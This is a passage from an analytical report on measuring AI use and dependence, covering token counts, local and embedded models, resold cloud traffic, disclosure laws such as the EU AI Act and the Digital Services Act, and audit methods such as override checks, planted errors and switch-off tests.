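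The table compares output tokens with a Google total that covers all kinds of tokens. In the 40-step bug fix described earlier, the agent read 68.5 input tokens for every token it wrote. If all ten million machines in the starting estimate did similar work, their total would be about 75 trillion tokens a day, or 70 percent of Google's. Leaving out cached tokens would reduce it to 4.5 trillion, or 4 percent. Most local use is probably shorter and simpler, so the ratio of input to output should be lower. Even with an exact count of machines, an accurate comparison would require knowing how Google counts tokens.

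### Important decisions on one computer

Even a small volume of uncounted tokens can include decisions that affect many people. For example, a benefits agency could have a local model recommend whether to approve each of 10,000 claims a day, with a 100-token explanation. At 30 tokens a second, a single computer could write all the recommendations in just over nine hours, plus the time needed to read the claims. If officials accepted them without checking, the agency would rely on that computer for millions of decisions a year, although its output would be about a millionth of the starting estimate.

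Local use that providers do not count is probably more sensitive than average in some fields, because hospitals, law firms and armed forces have the strongest reasons to keep their data private. Other local use is trivial, such as when hobbyists compare models or phones shorten notifications. Provider data cannot show how much local use is of each kind.

A developer can't withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, so the benefits agency would keep working through an outage at OpenAI or a ban on ChatGPT. Studies of such events would therefore miss the agency's dependence on AI, even though it could be in serious trouble if its computer failed or the only employee who understood the system left.

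Faults are also harder to fix on private machines. When a provider corrects a hosted model, every customer gets the new version, but owners of local copies must install the replacement themselves. SentinelLABS found the same compression format on 48 percent of exposed servers and warned that a flaw in it could affect many of them at once.

### When work moves off hosted services

Local inference can distort trends even when it is a small part of the total. If a law firm moves its contract reviews from a hosted model to its own server and then reviews twice as many, its provider's count falls to zero while the firm's reliance on AI grows. For a whole country, the change in counted tokens is

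growth in counted tokens = growth in all tokens × (counted share at the end / counted share at the start)

where each growth figure is a multiple. If total use rises by 50 percent while the uncounted share goes from 5 to 40 percent, the result is 1.5 × 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95. Published counts would fall by 5 percent during a period of rapid growth.

Software could produce such a shift without users noticing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sends easy questions to small local models and the rest to a large hosted one. The local models could answer 80.7 percent of the questions correctly. If the system identified four-fifths of those and sent everything else to the hosted model, the provider would lose about 65 percent of its requests, even though people asked as many questions as before.

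Matsuoka argues that a shift of this kind has begun, as companies cut spending on hosted models and bring work in-house. The paper presents scenarios, not measurements, and Matsuoka wanted two quarters of data before judging whether growth had slowed. Published totals have not declined so far. Google's API rate rose by about two-thirds between May and October 2026, and OpenRouter's traffic grew even faster. Some work may have moved to private machines, but not enough to offset the growth in hosted use.

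Work can also move from private machines to hosted services. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for conventional memory chips rose around 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, which makes a computer that can run a good model more expensive. A hobbyist whose old machine cannot run the newest open-weight models may start using them through OpenRouter instead. Counted tokens would then rise even if the hobbyist relied on AI no more than before.

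## Models embedded in other companies' products

When a model runs inside another company's product, a provider usually counts the tokens, unlike when a model runs on a private machine, but the provider often can't tell who used the model or why. The people affected may not know that a model was involved, and the company that trained it may know nothing about them.

### One complaint and five parties

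Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a kitchen ruined by a burst pipe, and the policyholder complains through the insurer's app. The app passes her message to complaint-handling software that the insurer rents from a vendor. The software replaces her name with a case number, adds instructions and some clauses from her policy, and sends about 3,000 tokens to a cloud company that hosts a model. The model returns 200 tokens containing a recommendation to reject the complaint and a draft letter. An employee clicks "send". Four months later, the policyholder wins an appeal to an ombudsman.

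Each party sees a different part of this:

| | Tokens | Text sent to the model | Who the policyholder is | The insurer's decision | The successful appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | No | Only her own message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer | Only if the vendor reports them | Her message, perhaps not the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software vendor | Yes | Yes | Only a case number | If staff record it in the software | Probably not |
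| Cloud company | Yes | It passes through the company's servers, but contracts may bar keeping or reading it | No | No | No |
| Model developer | At most a total | No | No | No | No |

The cloud company could report the exact token count without knowing that the text concerned an insurance claim for a destroyed kitchen. If the vendor bought access directly from the developer, the text would reach the developer's servers, but under the vendor's account, which might combine requests from forty insurers.

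### Counting tokens twice, once or never

The complaint's 3,200 tokens could be counted more than once or not at all, depending on which companies publish totals and what they include. If the vendor sent the request to Google's Gemini through OpenRouter, both OpenRouter and Google would count the tokens. If the vendor used Claude on Google's cloud, the tokens probably wouldn't appear in any published total. Google's API rate covers only its "first party models", according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and Anthropic's index gives shares of use instead of totals.

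Adding up companies' totals can therefore produce a large error. Suppose a developer reports 100 trillion tokens, 47 trillion of which ran on a cloud company's machines. The cloud company reports 80 trillion for all the models it hosts, including those 47 trillion. The two reports add up to 180 trillion, but the models processed only

100 + 80 − 47 = 133 trillion

so the sum is 35 percent too high. Counting tokens only where the model runs would fix this, but outsiders can't apply that rule unless companies say how much of their volume runs on someone else's machines.

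AI companies have a similar dispute about how to count revenue. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records the full value of Claude sales made through cloud partners as revenue and the partners' cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. If a partner takes $16 of a $100 sale, the first method gives $100 of revenue and the second gives $84.

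OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's way of counting revenue inflated the total by billions of dollars, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on the confidential prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026. Anthropic replied that accounting rules require this method because the company sets the price and delivers the service.

The partners' cut was about $351 million in 2025, so "billions" can't be right for that year. It is plausible for 2026, when Anthropic expected its annualised revenue to exceed $65 billion. If the partners' share of sales and their percentage cut stayed the same, the difference would be about $4.9 billion a year. Investors can make this calculation from the prospectus, but published token totals rarely come with enough detail to remove the overlap.

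### How much use goes through resellers

The prospectus also gives a rare split between direct and resold use. Amazon's and Google's clouds accounted for 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $2.16 billion, up from 32 percent in 2024 and 11 percent in 2023. The two companies also bill these customers, and at the end of 2025 they were collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

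The resold share of business use was probably even higher, because total revenue includes chatbot subscriptions. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid according to their use, and $789 million came from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). If all the cloud sales were usage-based, the clouds' share of usage-based revenue was

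2.16 / 3.8 ≈ 57%

The Anthropic Economic Index's API data include only traffic "routed directly through Anthropic", so by this estimate its API sample represents less than half of Claude's usage-based sales. Revenue is an imperfect guide to tokens, since cloud customers may use different models or get different discounts, and some cloud sales may have been subscriptions. The split has probably also changed since 2025. Microsoft now resells Claude too, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

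The missing customers may also differ from those in the sample. A bank that already keeps its records on Amazon's cloud can add Claude there without taking on a new supplier. Banks, hospitals and government agencies may therefore be more common among cloud customers than among direct customers, and their decisions often have serious consequences for other people.

A customer that buys directly from a developer may also be an intermediary, such as a software vendor. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If either sells a product built on Claude, its single account could represent a million users.

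The 375 Google customers that each processed over a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026 could include both companies that use the models themselves and vendors that serve thousands of other firms. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that by October, about 75 customers had each used at least 10 trillion tokens in 12 months.

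Linear interpolation between Google's quarterly API rates gives about 8.9 quadrillion tokens for the same year. If that count includes all of the 75 customers' tokens, they made up at least 8 percent of it. Google hasn't said how many of the 75 are vendors, so even a list of its largest customers would not show who the end users are.

Sales through intermediaries also seem to be growing. Pichai said in July that transactions on Google Cloud Marketplace, where other companies sell software to Google's cloud customers, had grown more than sevenfold in a year. Some of that software may not use AI.

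### Why the provider can't see more

One reason is that contracts can keep customers' text from a model's developer, as on Amazon Bedrock, or stop the provider from storing it. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all offered some business customers zero data retention or a similar arrangement, under which the provider does not keep the text after answering. Customers have good reason to want this, since a complaint about a burst pipe may include a home address and bank details.

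A provider that deletes the text of requests still has to count the tokens for billing. It could also have a classifier label each request before deleting the text, but it could not use the deleted text to answer new questions later. If a regulator asked in December how many job applications a model ranked in June, the provider could answer only if it had labeled hiring requests at the time.

Token counts can go back further than task data for other reasons too. Chatterji and colleagues had usage data from ChatGPT Enterprise customers who joined as early as January 2024, but the classifier that sorts their messages by task only became available on 30 October 2025.

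Even a provider that keeps every prompt may see only parts of a task. A vendor's complaint-handling software might send one request to label a message "water damage", a second to extract the dates, and a third to score the strength of the case from 0 to 100. Ordinary code then rejects every complaint that scores below 40. The model's score in effect decides the case, but the provider sees only a request for a number. If the vendor raises the cut-off to 60, more people have their complaints rejected, but the provider's logs stay the same.

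Vendors can also change models without telling anyone. If the insurer had tested its complaint software for unfair decisions and the vendor then switched from Claude to Gemini, the test results would no longer apply, and the insurer might not know.

Companies can change the model even for people who deliberately use a chatbot. Rijo reports that on 9 October 2026, Google removed two of the three models available to free Gemini users, leaving only Flash-Lite. Google documented the change but gave no reason. Policyholders have no help page to check when their insurer's vendor makes a similar change.

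### One prompt with three uses

Suppose a provider receives ten CVs with the instruction "rank these applicants, best first". The request could come from any of these situations:

- A programmer is testing new recruitment software with invented applicants.
- A recruiter has read all ten CVs and wants a second opinion.
- Software will invite the top three to an interview and reject the others automatically.

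The first does not affect anyone's job prospects, while in the third the model has decided seven people's applications. All three can have the same text and token count.

The provider has some clues about how the ranking is used. If the same ten CVs arrive 200 times in an afternoon, somebody is probably running a test. If the model can call a tool that sends rejection emails, the ranking probably has consequences. When the vendor's own code sends the emails, the provider has a much harder time telling the recruiter's second opinion from the automatic rejection. The instructions might include a line saying that a person will review the ranking, but the vendor may have written it years ago for a customer who has since stopped reviewing.

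A classifier that makes few errors can still give a very misleading total. Suppose 2 percent of ranking requests lead to automatic decisions, and a classifier labels 90 percent of both kinds of request correctly. The share it labels as automatic decisions is

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.116

or 11.6 percent, almost six times the true share. Only about 16 percent of the requests it flags really lead to automatic decisions. Researchers who knew the error rates could correct the total:

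(0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02

But to learn those error rates, they would need to know what happened after a sample of requests, and only the vendors or their customers can tell them that.

Purpose is uncertain even in chatbot conversations, where users often explain what they want. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic classified 44 percent of conversations that produced a plan or strategy as work and 49 percent as personal. For translations, the figures were 42 and 44 percent. Knowing that Claude translated a letter therefore reveals almost nothing about whether it was for work. An API request that contains only the letter gives a classifier even less information.

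### What direct API traffic shows about automation

Anthropic's API data show that businesses mostly use Claude for automation. Nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, which covers the September 2025 edition of the index. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that automation still dominated direct API traffic, while slightly more than half of chatbot conversations were augmentation.

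The label describes the exchange between Claude and whoever sent the request, so the automation share is high partly because software sends the requests. Software that submits an invoice and stores the answer doesn't discuss drafts with Claude, and Anthropic attributes the high share to the "programmatic nature" of API use. An accountant may still check every invoice before paying it. The automation share is therefore good evidence that companies have built Claude into their software, but much weaker evidence that nobody reviews the results.

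Between August and November 2025, office and administrative work rose by three percentage points to 13 percent of Anthropic's API records. Anthropic interprets this as businesses automating more routine work such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, rose from 44 to 46 percent, and the combined share of the ten most common tasks rose from 28 to 32 percent.

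A few large customers could also change these shares. A vendor that moved its email product from Bedrock to Anthropic's own API would raise the share of office work even if its users did nothing differently. Breaking the rise down by customer would show whether many companies contributed to it, and Anthropic could do this without naming them.

### AI that people don't notice

When AI is built into familiar products, it is harder to know whether someone has chosen to use a model. In July 2026, Pichai said that Google had combined its automatic AI Overviews with AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience". User figures for AI Mode will therefore be a weaker sign of deliberate use, because someone can start with an ordinary search and end up in a conversation with a model.

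Google has also built Gemini into its office software and YouTube. In June 2026, more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video. They chose to ask a question, but some may think of Ask YouTube as a feature of YouTube and not as AI.

People can also end up using an embedded model without having considered the company that made it. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic may use money from its stock-market listing to buy companies and put Claude into their products, so that Claude "may show up in the platforms you already use". A firm could then rely on Claude through its accounting software without having compared it with another model.

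Statistics on named chatbots miss this kind of use. The analytics company Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of US prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70 to 50 percent between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. The policyholder's complaint would not count as a prompt to any of the seven. Models could write every letter she receives from her insurer, bank and council, and she would still appear never to use AI.

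### Unapproved tools and survey answers

Some employees know they are using AI but hide it from their employers. Suppose the insurer bans chatbots, and a claims handler pastes a complaint into a personal account on her phone to get a draft reply. The insurer has no record of this. The provider has the text but may not know which company she works for, because she used a consumer account.

This affects comparisons between companies. When Chatterji and colleagues compared ChatGPT Enterprise customers with other public companies, they excluded firms they knew used other OpenAI products. But they warn that hidden use among the remaining non-adopters could make the differences between the two groups look smaller than they are.

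Surveys can reach the claims handler, but she may not answer truthfully. Chatterji and colleagues note that self-reported use can suffer from imperfect recall and reporting bias. An employee who doesn't realise that her email program uses AI will also answer "no" honestly. Suppose 60 percent of workers use AI, a fifth of them don't notice, and a tenth of those who notice deny it. The survey will find

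60% × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 43%

Both problems lower the result, but they need different remedies. Describing features such as suggested replies or automatic meeting notes would help people recognise AI they use without noticing, though it would not make someone admit to breaking a rule.

A list experiment can help when survey respondents might deny using AI. Researchers give half the respondents a list of four ordinary work habits and ask only how many apply to them. The other half get the same list plus "I use AI tools that my employer has not approved". If the average answer is 1.9 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, about 30 percent use unapproved tools. No respondent has to admit to using them, but the method needs a large sample and still misses people who don't know that a tool uses AI.

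### What deployers can see

One reply to these problems is that companies further down the supply chain have the missing information. The insurer knows what the model recommended, whether an employee changed it, what the policyholder received and whether she won her appeal. With these records, it can measure displaced judgment much better than a provider can.

Suppose the model recommends rejecting 12,000 complaints in a year. Employees overturn 240 of these recommendations, and the insurer rejects the other 11,760 complaints. Of the people rejected, 900 appeal to the ombudsman, and 400 of them win. Staff therefore let through 400 recommendations that the ombudsman later overturned, more than the 240 they overturned themselves. The insurer could estimate how many others should have won by reviewing a random sample of the rejections that weren't appealed.

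This is a good answer for a large company that keeps careful records, but a small insurer may not know that its complaint software contains a model. If the vendor treats its choice of model as a trade secret, the insurer can count decisions but can't tell which model influenced them. The insurer also can't count what its employees do on their own phones, and it has little reason to publish its error rate.

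A deployer also cannot detect monoculture from its own records. If forty insurers buy complaint software from ten vendors, and all ten vendors use the same model, each insurer sees only its own rejected customers. The developer may be able to tell that all ten vendors use its model, but not that the model keeps recommending rejection for the same kind of valid claim.

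## Reporting rules and other measures that could fill the gaps

Providers, software vendors and the companies that use their products each hold some of the facts missing from usage data, but few have to share them. New laws have begun to change this, mostly by requiring companies to count users or lost jobs.

### User counts in Europe

The EU AI Act's Annex XIII lists user numbers among the criteria for classifying a model, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them. The Act's duties for general-purpose models stayed in force when the EU delayed other parts of the law in July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

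Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to collect data on how many people use each model in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an outside study for the European Commission's research service. Every company that makes a model available would report each month how many people sent the model more than a set number of requests. Where an app needs no registration, the company would count IP addresses instead. An authority would then add up the reports for each model. Companies that serve few users would be exempt, but Röttger and colleagues expect that hundreds of others would have to report.

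One API account can serve a million people, so a company whose app runs on someone else's model would also report its own users. In the burst-pipe example, the software vendor would report the insurer's claims handlers. The count would probably miss the policyholder, because the study leaves out people who only receive a decision made with AI. Röttger and colleagues argue that including them would mean counting almost every internet user as reached by every major model. Leaving them out is reasonable for a count of users, but it excludes many of the people whom a model's mistakes could harm.

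The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to regularly publish their average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported 11.2 million for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. For the six months to September 2026, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million, or about 41 percent of the EU's population.

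That is a 17-fold rise in two years, but some of it may come from ChatGPT searching the web more often for people who already used it. Like any user count, the figure also doesn't show how much each person uses ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. OpenAI warns against using the figure for any other purpose.

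Services with at least 45 million monthly users face further duties. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess risks such as effects on elections and mental well-being.

Researchers will also gain a right to request internal data, which could reveal more about reliance than the user count does. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI how often people open a source after reading ChatGPT's answer. It is unclear how far the right extends to conversations that involve no search.

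### Asking employers about jobs

American proposals concentrate on employment. Since 2025, New York has asked employers that give notice of a mass layoff whether AI contributed. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer cited AI in a notice during the first year. Yet the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas found that US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts so far in 2026, or 21 percent of the total. New York has about 6 percent of American jobs, so its proportional share would be roughly 8,500 of those cuts.

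A count of zero is hard to believe, even though the two counts cover different periods and small layoffs need no notice. Challenger's figure may be too high. A company may sound efficient when it tells investors that AI is replacing staff, but saying so on a state form may bring trouble with regulators and unions.

Other governments are adopting similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026, and California's, which includes a quarterly public summary, will take effect in July 2027. Under a bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the Department of Labor would collect reports of layoffs linked to AI from federal agencies and large companies (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

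Layoff notices would miss much of AI's effect if companies mainly respond by hiring fewer people. New York's AI Labor Information Act would require businesses that are publicly traded or have more than 50 employees to report by 1 March each year how many workers AI had displaced and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI. The legislature has passed the bill, and its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

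The bill would also require employers to describe which tasks AI performs and how people oversee it. Of these American proposals, this requirement comes closest to showing where AI has replaced human judgment. But the insurer whose employee just clicks "send" on every rejection could truthfully report that a person approves each letter.

Employers may also not know which job changes AI caused. Suppose a firm loses a large customer in spring, buys a chatbot in summer and doesn't replace three clerks who leave in autumn. Its manager could honestly report that AI eliminated three positions, or none. The researcher Carol Rogers called for standard definitions at a Senate hearing in July, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Standard definitions would make reports easier to compare, but the manager still would not know whether the firm would have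 replaced the clerks without the chatbot.

Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the same hearing, suggested linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, instead of relying on managers to guess why hiring or wages changed. A bill before the Senate, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would provide the survey half of this data by adding questions about AI to federal surveys.

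### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies. Use and impact were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

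The largest companies publish usage data, but Google reports total usage without breaking it down by use, and Anthropic reports each use's share without the total. If either company published both, outsiders could calculate whether the volume of a use such as legal work was growing or only its share.

### Other ways to collect the facts

No single method covers all the gaps:

| | Models on private machines | AI inside other products | Whether people review the output | How people cope without the model |
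|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official business survey | Yes, if the right person answers | Only if the respondent notices it | Only what firms report | Only what firms expect |
| Panel of company spending | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Deployers' decision records | Yes | If the vendor names the model | Partly | No |
| Audit of staff overrides | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switch-off exercise | Yes | If the vendor takes part | No | Yes |

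A spending panel tracks what a fixed group of companies pays AI suppliers over time. The payments company Ramp, for example, builds an index of AI adoption from its customers' card and invoice payments. A firm that stops paying Anthropic and starts paying Google has probably switched, but one that stops paying any supplier may have given up on AI or started running models on its own servers. The panel also misses free chatbots and any model whose cost is included in the price of a product such as accounting software.

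Insurers could help detect monoculture because they cover many companies at once. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers work with AI providers to track policyholders' use and add up their own exposure across all policies. An insurer with forty business customers could then find that thirty depend on the same model. For now, insurers mostly lack this information because most of their AI risk comes from ordinary policies that don't mention AI.

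### Checking the people who check

The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems, in fields such as hiring and credit, to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. They will not have to publish the logs. The July 2026 amendments moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The burst-pipe complaint would probably fall outside the rules, since the Act's insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

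A useful record would include the model and version, the model's recommendation, the final decision and the result of any appeal. Recording how long the file was open would help identify approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read it.

The rate at which staff override a model is hard to interpret on its own. A deployer could make it more informative by having staff decide a random 2 percent of cases before they see the model's recommendation. The deployer could then use those first answers to calculate the switch fraction, which psychologists use to measure reliance.

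The second method is to plant errors in the model's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless bags. Suppose a bank slips 200 wrong recommendations into its loan officers' queue and they catch 120. The catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points. The bank must correct the other 80 before any applicant receives a decision, and the planted errors must resemble the model's real ones. If they are too obvious, the officers will seem more careful than they are.

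### Switching the model off

Outages and bans show how people cope without a model, but they come at unpredictable times and affect everyone at once. In a planned exercise, an organization can withdraw the model on randomly chosen days and compare the results with those from ordinary days. Engineers use the term "chaos testing" for deliberately disabling parts of a system, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require such tests where applicable.

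Suppose a hospital uses a model to write 50 discharge summaries a day. When it blocks its usual provider for a day but allows others, staff finish 48. When it blocks every model for a day, they finish 20. The hospital depends heavily on AI but hardly at all on that provider. Its token count alone could not distinguish between the two.

Managers should not tell staff the date in advance, because they might do the work early or put it off, as some of the Korean diary-keepers did. Managers also need a rule for ending the exercise, such as restoring the model once ten patients are waiting. How soon the queue reaches that length is a measure of dependence. But a one-day test is a poor guide to a month without AI, when exhausted staff might fall further behind or the hospital might hire more people. For some uses, such as monitoring patients in intensive care, even an hour without AI would be too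 dangerous, and managers would have to use a simulation instead.

### A minimum standard for token figures

Companies could make published token totals much more useful by adding a few lines. Here is what a fictional provider might state:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Period | 1,000 trillion tokens in November, worldwide |
| Token types | 620 trillion cached input, 290 trillion other input, 90 trillion output (40 trillion of it reasoning) |
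| Own products or customers | 550 trillion from its own products, 50 trillion from its own staff, 400 trillion from customers |
| Share from agents | 70 percent, counting every session in which the model called a tool |
| Resold traffic | 180 trillion of the customers' tokens ran on other companies' clouds |
| Changes of definition | Includes image tokens for the first time; the old definition gives 940 trillion |

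If October's total was 900 trillion, growth was 11 percent by the headline figure but 4 percent under the old definition. Anyone adding up the industry's tokens could subtract the 180 trillion that the cloud companies also count. The provider should also treat a new tokenizer as a change of definition, and report counts from both the old and new tokenizers for at least a month.

Google already meets part of this standard, since it gives a period for its total and publishes a separate rate for customers' use of its API. It does not break the total down by token type or give the share from agents. China's official count covers a stated period but does not list the companies included. Reporting the number of requests as well would take providers almost no effort and would help show whether token totals are rising because of more use or longer contexts.

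### Privacy, secrecy, burden and gaming

Token totals and user counts reveal little about individuals, but decision records can contain medical notes or bank details. Deployers could keep the records themselves and report only counts, such as how many AI recommendations their staff changed. Counts for small groups can still identify people, so a statistics office would have to merge or suppress those counts.

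Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a detailed breakdown could show rivals which of a provider's products was failing. A statistics office could collect such figures in confidence and publish only industry totals, as long as it also published the definitions. Without the definitions, outsiders would have the same trouble interpreting the totals as they have with China's count.

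Some reporting rules would burden far more companies than necessary. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes the state's proposed annual report, which it calls "intensive". A random sample of 2,000 firms would estimate the share using AI for a given task to within about 2 percentage points, and with fewer firms to survey, the state could question each one more carefully. The bill's sponsors want figures on every industry in every region, and the sample would be too small to make those reliable.

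Any reporting rule also gives companies a reason to adjust their numbers. The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million users, so a service just below that threshold benefits from counting users strictly. Companies that announce token totals to investors have the opposite incentive. If regulators required staff to override at least 5 percent of a model's recommendations, reviewers would override some just to meet the quota. Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them is harder to game, because reviewers don't know which cases are tests. A company could still make its own test easy, so an outside auditor could choose the errors instead.
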